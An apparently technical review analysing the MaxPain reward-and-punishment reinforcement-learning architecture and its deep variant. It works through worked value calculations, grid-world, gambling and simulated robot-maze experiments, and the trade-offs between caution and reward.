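A robot stands in front of a doorway one square wide, one step from the nearest wall-side square and ten moves from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a bump carries a penalty of 0.1, and both discount factors are 0.9. Entering the doorway has a reward value of 0.9⁹, or 0.387, and stopping has 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so entering gains 0.039. The pain value is −0.9 for entering and −0.81 for stopping, so entering loses 0.09. At w = 0.5 the robot therefore stays outside, even though the reward is ten times the penalty for a bump and a careful robot would get through without bumping into anything. Even if the goal were only two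 moves away, the robot would have no preference for going in.

The designer can raise w or shorten the pain horizon. The extra pain of entering works out as the pain discount factor times the cost of a bump, which gives the smallest w that brings the robot through:

| Pain discount factor | Extra pain of entering | Smallest w, goal 10 moves away | Smallest w, goal 20 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
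| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Both remedies have drawbacks. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the weight of every pain value from 0.5 to 0.3, so the robot also gives less weight to hazards it should avoid. Shortening the horizon removes the early warning that the worst-case backup was meant to provide. At a pain discount factor of 0.1, a square two steps out keeps only 1% of the pain value of a square beside the wall, and a small error in the robot's estimates would obscure it.

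Laroche and colleagues found the same kind of trap, which they call an attractor, in agents with several reward channels. In their example, an agent stands between two goals, each worth 1 and one move away, and reaching either ends the run. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 in each channel, because each channel's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that channel's goal next. The two values add up to 1.8, which is more than the 1 for going to either goal, so the agent waits forever. A discount factor below 0.5 removes the trap. In the maze game, an agent with γ = 0.9 went to the middle of the grid and stayed there until a ghost came close, while one with γ = 0.4 played almost perfectly. When they added noise to the rewards, however, the low discount factor left the agent unable to detect more distant fruit.

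MaxPain has only one reward channel, so two goals can't trap it like this. It gets trapped because its reward and pain values are based on different assumptions about what the robot will do next. The reward value of entering the doorway is calculated as if the robot will drive straight through to the goal, while the pain value is calculated as if it will ram the frame instead.

### Blending the best and worst case in one value

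A milder form of pessimism needs only one value table. Gaskett proposed it in 2003 as β-pessimistic Q-learning, and Klima and colleagues later built a more general version. Both replace the maximum in Q-learning's target with a weighted average of the best and the worst next action:

target = r + γ [ (1 − κ) max Q(s′, ·) + κ min Q(s′, ·) ]

At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. In Gaskett's version, the weight sets how pessimistic the agent is. Klima and colleagues treat it as the probability that an attacker or a fault takes control on the next step and takes the worst possible action. Their attacker chooses from the agent's own actions, as MaxPain's pain-seeking policy does, whereas in older work on learning against an opponent, such as Littman's Minimax-Q, the opponent has its own set of moves. The agent learns the attack without carrying it out.

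Training doesn't have to include an attack, but the agent does need some idea of what the bad actions lead to. If it stores its values in a table, it has to have tried those actions.

Klima and colleagues tested the method on a walk along a cliff, where each move carried a penalty of 1, and a fall carried a penalty of 100 and sent the agent back to the start. They also tested it on a grid with puddles, where two learners controlled one robot, one choosing the vertical moves and the other the horizontal ones. On this grid, a larger κ produced a longer route that stayed further from the puddles.

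Applying the same formula to the punishments in Wang and Uchibe's U-maze shows how it grades the warning:

| κ | Beside a wall | One step out | Two steps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

A robot that expects to lose control on one step in ten predicts almost no pain when it is two steps from a wall, because it would have to lose control several times in quick succession to hit it. Even if it expects to lose control on half its steps (κ = 0.5), the value beside a wall is less than a quarter of the full worst case. The pure minimum corresponds to losing control on every step, which is far above any realistic rate of failure.

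The blended value also describes a single future, unlike MaxPain's combined score. If the robot loses control with probability κ on each step, its best choice is the action with the highest blended value. MaxPain's plain sum matches such a future only if κ varies from place to place. At the junction with one exit worth 5 and another worth −1, the sum corresponds to κ = 1/6. If the good exit were worth 50, κ would be about 1/51, and if it were worth 1, κ would be 1/2. MaxPain therefore behaves as if the robot's steering were least reliable where there is least to gain.

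The separate channel lets the robot be pessimistic about pain without being pessimistic about reward. In a single blended value, κ applies to both pain and reward. For example, a route might have ten junctions, each with a harmless wrong turn that ends the run without reward, and a goal worth 5 after the last. With γ = 0.9, MaxPain's reward value at the first junction is 1.94 and its pain value is 0. A blended learner with κ = 0.1 values the same junction at 0.68. This reduction of almost two-thirds comes entirely from the risk of missing the goal, since nothing on the route can hurt the robot. The blended learner would therefore choose a safer but less rewarding task nearby more often than it should.

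κ is also harder to adjust than w, because it is built into every entry of the table and changing it means relearning the table. The blend must use the same time horizon for pain and reward. Even so, the blended value is the more principled choice for a designer who has a good estimate of how often control fails. MaxPain makes more sense if the failure rate is unknown, or if missing a reward and getting hurt are different kinds of loss.

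### Untried actions look painless

MaxPain's update rule changes exploration in two opposing ways. Wang and Uchibe credit MaxPain and Deep MaxPain with better exploration, but the values imply that this should hold only for part of learning.

When a pain table starts at zero, untried actions look painless, and this effect drove Piccolo and colleagues' simulated prey to explore. The worst-case backup strengthens the effect because it lowers the value of harmless actions as well.

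For example, an agent in a corner hits the north wall, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of that action drops from 0 to −0.01. The agent then stops for one step. Under the best-case backup, stopping keeps its value of 0, and the agent might do it again. Under the worst-case backup, the target for stopping is 0.9 × −0.01, so its value falls slightly below zero. The three untried actions, including hitting the east wall, now have higher values than stopping, even though stopping was harmless. An agent that acts on pain alone will therefore try every action in the corner before it repeats a safe one there.

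This drives the agent to explore, but also causes some early collisions. The reward table doesn't encourage exploration, because zero is the lowest value a reward can have. After the first success, an untried action looks less rewarding than the known route, so only the pain channel or randomness can lead the agent to try new actions. A lower w gives the pain channel more weight.

A neural network may predict some pain for an action the robot has never tried, because its starting values are not exactly zero and a bump against one wall also changes its predictions for other walls that look similar.

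### Risky routes the robot never tests

Once the agent has tried most of the actions nearby, novelty influences it less and the pain gradient mainly determines where it goes. The robot then keeps to open space. One step out from the wall squares in the finished U-maze, moving further out has a pain value of −0.729 and moving in has a pain value of −0.9. If the robot chooses by softmax on pain alone with a temperature of 0.02, it is about 5,000 times as likely to move out as to move in. With a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is only 1.4, so the temperature determines how strongly the same pain values affect the robot's route.

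The doorway calculation assumed that the robot already knew about the goal on the other side. If it tried the doorway early on, hit the frame and withdrew, it may never have found the goal. In that case, entering and stopping both have a reward value of zero, so at every setting of w below 1 the pain value makes stopping score higher, and the robot will go through only by random choice.

Using the minimum also makes the robot learn danger faster than safety. One bad action is enough to lower the value of a whole square, but the value rises again only after the robot finds that every action there is harmless, including the one that caused pain. If somebody removes a wall, the old value remains until the robot drives at the spot where the wall was, and the pain-avoiding policy steers it away from that spot.

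Starting the pain values low would prevent some of the early collisions. Mahajan and Seymour compare pessimistic starting values to animals' fear of new things, and warn that such priors can persist after an environment has become safer. The worst-case backup would make this persistence more likely. If every action in the U-maze began at −1, a square's value would stay at −1 until the robot had tried all five actions there, because a single untested action would keep the minimum at −1. Under the best-case backup, one harmless action would be enough to start raising the value.

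In Wang and Uchibe's trial-and-error run, the agent reached the goal quickly early on and later stayed in the safe squares for long periods, which fits both effects. This was a single run in a maze without rewards, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

In a task with rewards, the robot's behaviour depends largely on whether it finds the goal before the pain values have spread. A low learning rate for pain, like the one in Wang and Uchibe's robot mazes, gives the robot more time to find the goal but leads to more collisions.

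## Grid-world and mountain-car experiments

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour reported that MaxPain made learners safer early in training. But in later simulations by Fujita and colleagues, MaxPain hit walls as often as an ordinary learner at first, became much safer with practice, and earned less reward.

### The 2017 experiments

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain on benchmark tasks that included a grid world and a "delayed" version of the mountain-car problem. In their abstract, they report better performance and "substantially improved" early exploration and learning, which led to much "safer" behaviour. The abstract gives no scores, settings or baselines, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Q-learning is the natural comparison because they criticise best-case predictions "as in Q-learning".

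The two tasks test different abilities. In a grid world, the experimenter knows the whole map and can count every collision, and a small table can hold all the values. In the mountain-car problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal. The learner must discover that the car first has to move away from the goal, up the opposite slope, to gain speed. In the usual version, the car loses 1 point on every time step until it reaches the top.

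MaxPain would do badly with that usual scoring. Every signal is negative, so the reward table would stay at zero and the choice of action would depend entirely on the pain table. But the worst-case backup assumes that the car will go on to avoid the top forever, which gives a discounted total of −1 / (1 − γ), or −10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Nearly every action would end up with that value, whether or not it helped the car gain speed. Only a car about to reach the top whatever it did would have a better one. The falling values might still drive the car to the top during learning, by pushing it towards actions it had not tried, but the finished table wouldn't show how to get there.

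A useful mountain-car test of MaxPain needs a reward at the top of the hill, and any punishment should come from particular events rather than the passage of time. The same applies to any task where the designer uses a small penalty per step to hurry the agent.

### A safe goal and a risky one

Fujita and colleagues built five 20×20 grids with the same layout. A wide passage runs from the starting square to a goal worth 1, and a narrow passage branches off it to a goal worth 2. The agent can move north, south, east or west. If it moves into a wall, it receives −1 and stays where it is. Reaching either goal ends the episode and sends the agent back to the start. The goal worth 2 is riskier to reach because the narrow passage has walls close by on both sides.

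They compared three learners: plain SARSA with a single table of values, MaxPain, and OVaRLAP, their own model of learning in the brain's dopamine system. OVaRLAP uses a neural network in which nearby squares share connections, so a single bump also lowers the values of the surrounding squares. In the two table-based learners, a bump changes the value of only the square the agent hit.

Each learner had 50 runs of 500 episodes in each grid and started every run with all its values at zero. All three used a learning rate of 0.1, a softmax temperature of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, except that MaxPain's discount factor for pain was 0.5. MaxPain weighted reward and pain equally.

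In the first episodes, MaxPain and SARSA hit walls about equally often, and OVaRLAP hit them less often than either. MaxPain's count then fell quickly and ended up the lowest of the three, while after 50 episodes OVaRLAP hit walls about as often as SARSA. SARSA earned the most reward per step, followed by OVaRLAP and then MaxPain. The ranking stayed the same when the experimenters randomised the starting square.

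After 100 episodes, all three learners took a similar number of steps to reach a goal, so MaxPain's lower reward didn't come from travelling slowly. The likely reason is that it went to the goal worth 1 more often.

The learned values fit this explanation. SARSA never developed a barrier of low values on the way to the richer goal. OVaRLAP had one after five episodes, but it was gone by episode 500 because the value of the goal had spread back along the passage. In MaxPain the barrier kept growing throughout training.

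### Why the barrier stays

This is because Fujita and colleagues attached values to squares, so the value of hitting a wall is the value of the wall square. Once hitting the wall is the lowest-valued action, its pain value settles, as in the U-maze, at the total discounted penalty for hitting the wall forever, which here is −1 / (1 − 0.5) = −2.

Each step away from the wall halves the pain:

| Square the agent moves into | Final pain value |
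|---|---|
| Wall | −2 |
| Free square beside a wall | −1 |
| One step further out | −0.5 |
| Two steps further out | −0.25 |

The paper's rule uses the sum of reward and pain values to pick the worst action, but the reward values rarely change the result here. Bumping into a wall delays the reward by only one step, so the wall square's reward value is almost as high as its neighbours', while its pain value is much higher.

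In a passage one or two squares wide, every free square is beside a wall, so the pain value is −1 throughout. Along the middle of a passage three squares wide, it is −0.5. When an agent turns from the middle of the wider passage into a narrow one, the pain value therefore falls by 0.5, and training doesn't reduce this drop.

Whether the richer goal makes up for this depends on how far away it is. Suppose an agent at the turning is ten moves from either goal. Ignoring wasted moves, the first step towards the richer goal has a reward value of 2 × 0.95⁹, or 1.26, and the first step towards the other has half that, 0.63. If these were the only two options, an agent with a temperature of 0.5 that used only reward would take the narrow passage 78% of the time. With pain included, the combined values are 0.26 and 0.13, and it would do so 56% of the time.

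When the goals are equally far away, the narrow passage has the higher combined value only if that distance is at most 14 moves. From 15 moves on, the agent prefers the goal worth 1, and many routes on a 20×20 grid are longer than that. The true limit is probably shorter, because Fujita and colleagues used SARSA for the reward channel, and its values account for the moves a fairly random agent wastes.

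These numbers also explain why the barrier took so long to grow. The target for each bump includes half of the wall's current pain value, so each bump closes only 5% of the remaining gap to −2. Starting from zero, a wall square reaches −1 after about 14 bumps and −1.8 after about 45. The agent has to bump into each wall square separately, and updates to the neighboring free squares can use only the value that wall square has reached so far. As the agent comes to avoid the passage, it bumps into those walls less often, which slows the growth. But nothing in the task raises the values again, because bumping into a wall is still punished.

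As at the doorway, giving pain less weight or a shorter horizon would lower the barrier. With a pain discount factor of 0.1, the extra penalty for turning into the narrow passage would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Fujita and colleagues showed that MaxPain can be too cautious, but they tested only one setting, so it may not be too cautious at others.

### How MaxPain avoids the walls

The same values show how MaxPain came to hit so few walls. In a long, straight corridor, using the final values, a temperature of 0.5 and no reward, the chance of hitting a wall on any one step works out as follows:

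| Width of corridor | SARSA | MaxPain |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 12% | 12% |
| Two squares | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Three squares | 2.4% | 0.9% |

In the two narrower corridors, both learners value hitting a wall exactly 1 lower than any other move, so they make the same mistakes. MaxPain's values are lower there, but by the same amount for every move, so this doesn't affect its choices. In the widest corridor the squares differ, and MaxPain mostly keeps to the middle. It spends about a third of its time beside a wall, compared with nearly three-fifths for SARSA, and is also less likely to hit the wall when beside one.

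In these grids, MaxPain is safer mainly because it stays out of narrow passages. Inside one, it steers no better than SARSA. Staying out also means giving up the richer goal, so the lower collision count and the lower reward have largely the same cause. That may be a good trade for a robot that can choose between routes, but a robot whose only route is a narrow corridor would get little protection from the second channel at this temperature.

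Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would cut both learners' chance of a bump in a corridor one square wide from 12% to less than 1%. They would be no less cautious about the passage itself, but they would explore less because their actions would be less random.

### When the walls stop hurting

Fujita and colleagues also tested whether the learners could unlearn an aversion to painful walls. After 500 episodes, they made the walls harmless, changed nothing else, and tracked the average value of the wall squares. OVaRLAP lost its aversion faster than SARSA and MaxPain did.

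The two table-based learners must learn about each wall square separately, by hitting it. One harmless bump changes MaxPain's pain value only slightly, because the target is half the pain value of the worst action still available, which is often hitting the same wall again. In that case, a wall at −2 has a target of −1, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to −1.9. Halving the pain value takes about 14 harmless bumps. SARSA's target depends on what the agent does next, which is usually a harmless move, so about seven bumps halve the effect of the old penalty.

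Recovery is even harder in a narrow passage. If the agent keeps hitting the left wall and finds it harmless, hitting the right wall becomes the worst action, with a value still at −2. Until the agent tries the right wall too, the value of hitting the left wall rises only to −1, and the squares between the walls keep their full pain value of −1.

The agent also has little reason to collect this evidence. In a corridor three squares wide, an agent beside a single wall hits it on about 3% of its steps, and an agent in the middle can't hit a wall. OVaRLAP avoids most of this delay because a harmless bump also raises the values of nearby squares. This benefit comes from sharing what the agent learns between similar places, and a MaxPain agent could do the same if it used a network instead of a table.

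### A maze with pain and no reward

Wang and Uchibe's worst-case agent was even more overcautious in the U-maze, where reaching the goal earned nothing, and it ended up spending long periods on two safe squares. It still scored better than the best-case agent, but in this maze a better score only means fewer or later collisions. Collisions alone are a poor measure of how useful an agent is, because a robot that never left a safe square would score best.

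MaxPain didn't get stuck in Fujita and colleagues' grids and kept reaching goals about as quickly as the other learners. Several differences helped. Both goals carried a reward, there was no "stop" action, and pain faded by half with every step. The temperature was also high compared with the differences in pain value between safe squares. If one free square has a pain value of −0.5 and another −0.25, an agent with a temperature of 0.5 is only about 1.6 times as likely to choose the safer one, so it keeps moving.

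MaxPain therefore had a different drawback in each experiment. It still finished the task when there was a reward to pursue, although it tended to take the smaller reward, but when it could learn only from pain, it no longer worked toward finishing the task.

### Gambling tasks

Lin and colleagues used MaxPain as a baseline in a simulated gambling task. The player goes left or right, makes one forced move, and then receives 50 random payouts. The payouts on each side come from a mixture of two bell curves, so one side might usually lose a little but sometimes win a lot. Lin and colleagues generated 100 scenarios, with each curve's average payout between −100 and 100, and repeated each scenario 100 times. They counted how many scenarios each learner won against each of the others.

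| Opponent | MaxPain's wins : losses |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 53 : 47 |
| Double Q-learning | 57 : 43 |
| SARSA | 48 : 52 |
| Split Q-learning, first version | 74 : 26 |
| Split Q-learning, second version | 61 : 39 |
| Positive rewards only | 66 : 34 |
| Negative rewards only | 82 : 18 |

Double Q-learning keeps two estimates of the same value to correct for overoptimism. Averaged over its seven opponents, MaxPain won 63% of the time, Q-learning 62% and SARSA 60%. Lin and colleagues report lower averages of 55.68%, 55.05% and 53.41%, apparently because they counted each learner as one of its own opponents. The three are practically level by either calculation. A 53 to 47 result in 100 scenarios could easily be luck.

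MaxPain's clear wins over Split Q-learning are more surprising, but the worst-case backup can't have caused them. After the first choice the player has only one move, so the worst next action is also the best one, and both backups give the same value. The gap must come from other differences between the programs. The task is a fair test of how learners handle mixed wins and losses, but it can't test the effect of pessimism about later choices.

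Lin and colleagues also used the Iowa Gambling Task but report no MaxPain score for it. In this task, a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money overall, while the other two pay less per card but gain money overall. The worst-case backup would make little difference here, because each draw gives its win and loss immediately and no later move can make them worse.

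Their third test was the video game Pac-Man, where later moves matter a great deal, and they write that MaxPain performed poorly. In their version, the agent loses 500 points for touching a ghost and earns 10 for eating a dot. The size of the ghost penalty could explain the poor result. With their discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring the ghost's own movement, a step towards a ghost 20 moves away has a worst-case pain value of about −189, and a step away from it has a value of about −170. The difference of about 18 is more than a dot is worth, so an agent that weighed the two channels equally would turn away from food to avoid a ghost that far away. The game also takes off 1 point per time step, which adds to the pain values although it has nothing to do with danger.

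A learner can be excessively cautious without using a worst-case backup. Lin and colleagues designed one of their two-channel learners to imitate chronic pain by halving the weight of new rewards and making old rewards fade faster than old punishments. It hid in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored dots right in front of it.

### Was early learning safer?

The early phase of learning matters most for a robot that learns on real hardware. In 2026 Wang and Uchibe still listed faster early learning and safe exploration among the benefits of MaxPain and its successors, particularly for robot navigation. Fujita and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original, table-based algorithm helps in this phase.

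With the paper's settings, MaxPain could hardly be safer than SARSA at first. The first bump into a wall lowers the value of hitting it to −0.1 with both methods. If the agent is in a square with three harmless moves, all still valued at zero, the chance that it hits the same wall on its next move falls from 25% to 21% with either method. After five bumps into that wall, the chance is about 12% for MaxPain and 13% for SARSA. The worst-case backup has had little effect by then. Even if the value of hitting the wall is already −0.45, the first update to a free square beside it lowers that square's value by only about 0.02.

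Normalisation is the most likely reason for the different result in 2017. Elfwing and Seymour's agent scaled its two predictions before combining them, and Fujita and colleagues left this step out. Scaling can give a small early pain value a large effect immediately. For example, if the agent divides every pain value by the largest one so far, the value of the first bump changes from −0.1 to −1. At the same temperature, the chance of hitting the same wall again is then about 4% instead of 21%. The agent would still have to hit each new wall once to learn about it, but it would repeat the mistake far less often. The single-value learner would get the same benefit from scaling, so a fair comparison would have to scale its values too.

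How each learner stores its values could matter as much. In Fujita and colleagues' grids, OVaRLAP, which shares what it learns between nearby squares, was the only learner that was safer from the start. Moderate sharing improved its performance, but very broad sharing made it worse. A mountain car's position and speed vary continuously, so a learner has to group similar situations or estimate values from shared features. One painful event then changes the values of many situations, including some the car has not yet been in. A MaxPain agent could therefore start to avoid danger much sooner in that task than in a grid where every wall has its own stored value.

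The choice of baseline probably explains less. MaxPain should have a larger advantage over Q-learning than over SARSA, which is already more cautious. But that advantage depends on punishment estimates spreading from walls to the squares around them, which takes time for any of these learners, so it would show up more in the middle of training than in the first few episodes.

The rule for picking the worst next action is an even less likely cause. Lin and colleagues describe the 2017 algorithm as using one common value to pick both the best and the worst next action, as Fujita and colleagues' version does. In any case, Deep MaxPain's rule gives different results only once the agent has found a reward.

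Both results may also be right about different stretches of training. MaxPain's collisions in Fujita and colleagues' grids started high and then fell quickly, so counting all collisions in the first 100 episodes could show MaxPain to be safer than SARSA, even though the first few episodes showed no difference. Elfwing and Seymour's abstract doesn't define "early". A total over 100 episodes would be a reasonable measure for a robot that can take hundreds of bumps, but it would be of little use for one that breaks on the fifth.

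## Deep MaxPain and the first robot experiments

A lookup table needs an entry for every situation, so it can't work for a robot that sees through a camera. In *Deep reinforcement learning by parallelizing reward and punishment using the MaxPain architecture* (2018), Jiexin Wang, Stefan Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe replaced MaxPain's two tables with neural networks and called the result Deep MaxPain. Their follow-up, *Modular deep reinforcement learning from reward and punishment for robot navigation* (2021), added automatic weighting of the two channels, a network that combines camera images with laser range readings, and a trial on a physical robot.

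### From tables to networks

Deep MaxPain builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. A DQN takes a sensor reading and outputs a value for every action. The robot stores each move in a replay buffer as a state, an action, a signal and the next state. Training draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the Q-learning targets.

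Deep MaxPain does this once for reward and once for pain:

reward error = [ r⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, ·) − Q⁺(s, a) ]²

pain error = [ r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, ·) − Q⁻(s, a) ]²

Both networks can learn from moves that another policy produced. The pain network can therefore learn the values of a pain-seeking policy that the robot never follows, provided the buffer contains enough painful moves.

A network shares what it learns between similar-looking places, so correcting one prediction can make others worse. As a result, its predictions are not guaranteed to converge, as they are with a pain table.

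### Mixing two policies

MaxPain adds its reward and pain values, which works poorly when their scales differ. Gupta, Anand and colleagues note in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* that modules sharing control of one agent often have incomparable reward scales, as well as conflicting goals.

The reward and pain scales can differ even when the values are about the same size, as the settings from the robot mazes show. Reaching the goal earns 5 and each collision costs 0.5, with discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain. Suppose the robot moves on a grid and is 20 moves from the goal, and its next step would take it into a square beside a wall. The reward values are 4.13 for moving forward and 4.09 for stopping, a difference of 0.04. The pain values are −4.5 for moving forward and −4.05 for stopping, a difference of 0.45. If the robot adds the values,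 it moves forward only when w is above about 0.92.

Deep MaxPain avoids this by turning each set of values into a policy before mixing them:

π⁺(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q⁺(s, a)/τ⁺)

π_avoid(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q⁻(s, a)/τ⁻)

π(a|s) = w π⁺(a|s) + (1 − w) π_avoid(a|s)

The pain-seeking policy would use exp(−Q⁻(s, a)/τ⁻), which favours the most painful action. Reversing the sign gives the pain-avoiding, or "flipped", policy. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so w now weights two quantities of the same size. The two temperatures compensate for the difference in scale between the reward and pain values. With τ⁺ = 0.01 and τ⁻ = 0.1, for example, the reward policy is 62 times as likely to move forward as to stop, and the pain-avoiding policy is 90 times as likely to stop as to move forward.

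But mixing policies makes compromise harder. For example, a robot at a bend might be able to cut the corner, take a wide turn or stop. The table below gives invented probabilities for these actions under each policy. The last column shows what the robot gets by instead dividing each value by its temperature, adding the results and applying softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling the products.

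| Action | Reward policy | Pain-avoiding policy | Mixed policies, w = 0.5 | Added values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 3.7% |
| Take a wide turn | 39% | 39% | 39% | 92.7% |
| Stop | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 3.7% |

The wide turn is acceptable under both policies, so adding the scaled values makes it the clear favourite. Mixing the policies amounts to choosing one at random to follow, and the robot cuts the corner almost a third of the time. The pain channel can't rule out an action, so if the reward policy always picks a certain move, a robot with w = 0.5 makes that move at least half the time, however painful it is.

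### Combining camera and lidar

The network in the 2021 paper combines colour images from a single camera with readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance to surrounding surfaces. In the 2026 version of the system, Wang and Uchibe encode both inputs into one shared set of features, which feeds the separate reward and pain parts of the network.

The camera suits the reward signal because it can distinguish the goal, a red cylinder, from the maze walls by colour, which lidar can't detect. Lidar measures how close the walls are, which is most of the information the pain network needs.

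This also suggests that pain values transfer to a new building more easily than reward values. A wall 20 cm away is a hazard in any building, but the distance to the goal usually depends on the layout, and two identical corridors can be very different distances from it. The published maze experiments don't test this, because the robot learned each maze separately.

### Weights that change with the situation

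In MaxPain and the 2018 version of Deep MaxPain, the designer set w by hand. The 2021 paper introduced two rules that set w automatically in each state. Both compare the reward value of the robot's best action, V⁺, with the size of the pain value of its worst action, |V⁻|.

The hard-max rule sets w to 1 if V⁺ is larger and to 0 if |V⁻| is larger, so the robot follows one policy or the other. The softmax rule changes w gradually. Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference*, use the same rule in their own robot learner and write it as:

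w = exp(βV⁺) / [ exp(βV⁺) + exp(β|V⁻|) ]

The weight depends only on the difference between V⁺ and |V⁻|, and β sets how sharply it responds to that difference. At β = 0, each policy gets half the weight. As β grows, the rule approaches hard-max.

### Where the robot switches policies

With the reported settings, the hard-max rule gives the pain-avoiding policy control over much of a maze. A robot that can hit the same wall again and again has a worst-case pain value of −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5 beside that wall. This is equal in size to the reward for reaching the goal. Each step away from the wall multiplies the pain value by 0.9, while each extra move from the goal multiplies the reward value by only 0.99. A robot n moves from the goal has V⁺ = 5 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the following switching points once both networks have fully learned their values:

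| Robot's position | Worst-case pain value | Where it follows the reward policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a wall | −5 | Nowhere (a tie one move from the goal) |
| One step out | −4.5 | Within 11 moves of the goal |
| Two steps out | −4.05 | Within 21 moves |
| Three steps out | −3.65 | Within 32 moves |

Each extra step of clearance from the walls extends the range of the reward policy by about ten moves. In a corridor where the robot can never be more than two steps from a wall, the pain-avoiding policy controls the robot anywhere more than 21 moves from the goal. That policy keeps the robot away from the walls but doesn't guide it along the corridor.

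Narrow doorways are a bigger problem. Every position in a doorway one square wide is beside a wall, so the robot follows the pain-avoiding policy there until its last move before the goal. It can get through only if that policy happens to pick the right direction.

The softmax rule softens the switch. For a robot 20 moves from the goal, where V⁺ is 4.13, the share of control that goes to the reward policy is:

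| Robot's position | Hard-max | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a wall | 0 | 0.30 | Less than 0.001 |
| One step out | 0 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two steps out | 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

At β = 1 the robot keeps making progress even beside a wall, but the reward policy has 30% of the control there, where a mistake is most likely to cause a collision.

Before the robot has found the goal, its reward values should be close to zero everywhere. The hard-max rule then selects the pain-avoiding policy wherever the robot has learned about a wall. Wang and Uchibe suggest a similar explanation for why collisions fell quickly early on in a later version of the algorithm. After the first success, reward values spread backwards from the goal, and the rule selects the reward policy in a growing area.

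In practice the pain values probably don't reach their full size. When Wang and Uchibe trained a softened version in the largest maze, they thought the hard-max rule selected mainly the reward channel by the end. With fully learned values, that would happen only if the robot stayed close to the goal or far from walls. But if the pain values reached only half their full size, the reward policy would be in control within 69 moves of the goal, even beside a wall.

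Slow learning makes this plausible. In a table with their pain learning rate of 0.001, the value of hitting a particular wall would need about 6,900 updates to get halfway to −5. This estimate is only a rough guide, because a network learns differently and can reuse each stored bump many times. Slow learning also implies that more painful experience could make the robot worse at reaching the goal, because the pain-avoiding policy would take control in more of the maze.

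### The size of the punishment

These switching points depend on what happens after a collision. In their 2024 and 2026 descriptions of the mazes, Wang and Uchibe name only the goal as an absorbing state, meaning one that ends the episode, and charge the robot 0.5 for each collision. A collision therefore doesn't seem to end the episode. The descriptions don't say whether the robot can hit the same wall again on its very next move, which makes a large difference:

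| After a collision | Pain value beside a wall | Reward policy in control beside a wall |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can hit the wall again at once | −5 | Nowhere |
| It must spend one move backing away first | −2.63 | Within 64 moves of the goal |
| The episode ends | −0.5 | Within 230 moves |

The 2021 paper proposed a constraint that links the sizes of the two signals to their discount factors. The later papers refer to this constraint without restating it, but the settings suggest that it keeps the worst possible total pain from exceeding the goal reward:

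collision penalty / (1 − γ⁻) ≤ goal reward

The settings meet this limit exactly, since 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

With the hard-max rule, breaking the limit could stop the robot from ever following the reward policy. If the collision penalty were 1 instead of 0.5, the pain value beside a wall would be −10. Even one move from the goal, the robot would then follow the reward policy only if it were at least seven steps from the wall, and few mazes have that much open space. Raising the pain discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 instead would also give a pain value of −10 beside the wall, and the pain would fade more slowly with distance. Doubling the penalty to make the robot safer could therefore prevent it from ever finishing its task.

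The automatic weights bring back the scale problem that mixing policies was meant to solve. Each policy's probabilities don't depend on the other channel's scale, but the rule that chooses between the policies still compares raw values. Takahashi and colleagues warn that when reward and punishment have very different scales, the agent may use one policy and ignore the other.

Their own definition of value shows how arbitrary the comparison can be. They multiply each channel's total by 1 − γ, a common way to keep values on the scale of a single reward. This doesn't change how either channel ranks actions. With the Deep MaxPain settings, however, it would reduce the goal's value to 0.05 and the worst pain beside a wall to −0.5. The two were equal in size before, but the pain would now be ten times as large.

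### The simulated mazes

Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe tested the 2021 system in Gazebo, a simulator that models a robot's movements, sensors and collisions. They ran a simulated Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled research robot, through three mazes. One was U-shaped, one was T-shaped, and the third had three rooms. Wang and Uchibe describe the mazes as increasingly difficult, with longer routes, more obstacles and less obvious safe paths.

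In the 2026 description, the robot starts each episode in a fixed area but faces a random direction, so it can't succeed by memorising a sequence of turns. It chooses from a few preset movements (five in the 2024 version) until it reaches the red cylinder. The experimenters measure the number of steps it takes and its collision rate.

The 2021 paper's abstract reports improvements in all three mazes but gives no figures. Wang and Uchibe used the same mazes again in 2024, training each method five times in each maze. Their baselines were DQN, Deep MaxPain with the hard-max rule, and soft Q-learning, a single-value method with a less extreme backup. The softened methods, both single-value and two-channel, generally took shorter routes and had fewer collisions than DQN and Deep MaxPain.

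The paper's text doesn't report how Deep MaxPain compared with DQN, the comparison that would show what the second channel adds. In 2026, Wang and Uchibe found that DQN had the longest routes and the highest collision rates, particularly in the three-room maze. But the two-channel methods they tested were later, softened ones, not the original Deep MaxPain.

The 2024 settings also put DQN at a disadvantage. DQN used a discount factor of 0.9 for everything, while Deep MaxPain used 0.99 for reward. These factors give very different values for a goal worth 5:

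| Distance from the goal | DQN, γ = 0.9 | Deep MaxPain's reward channel, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 1.94 | 4.57 |
| 30 moves | 0.24 | 3.74 |
| 50 moves | 0.03 | 3.06 |

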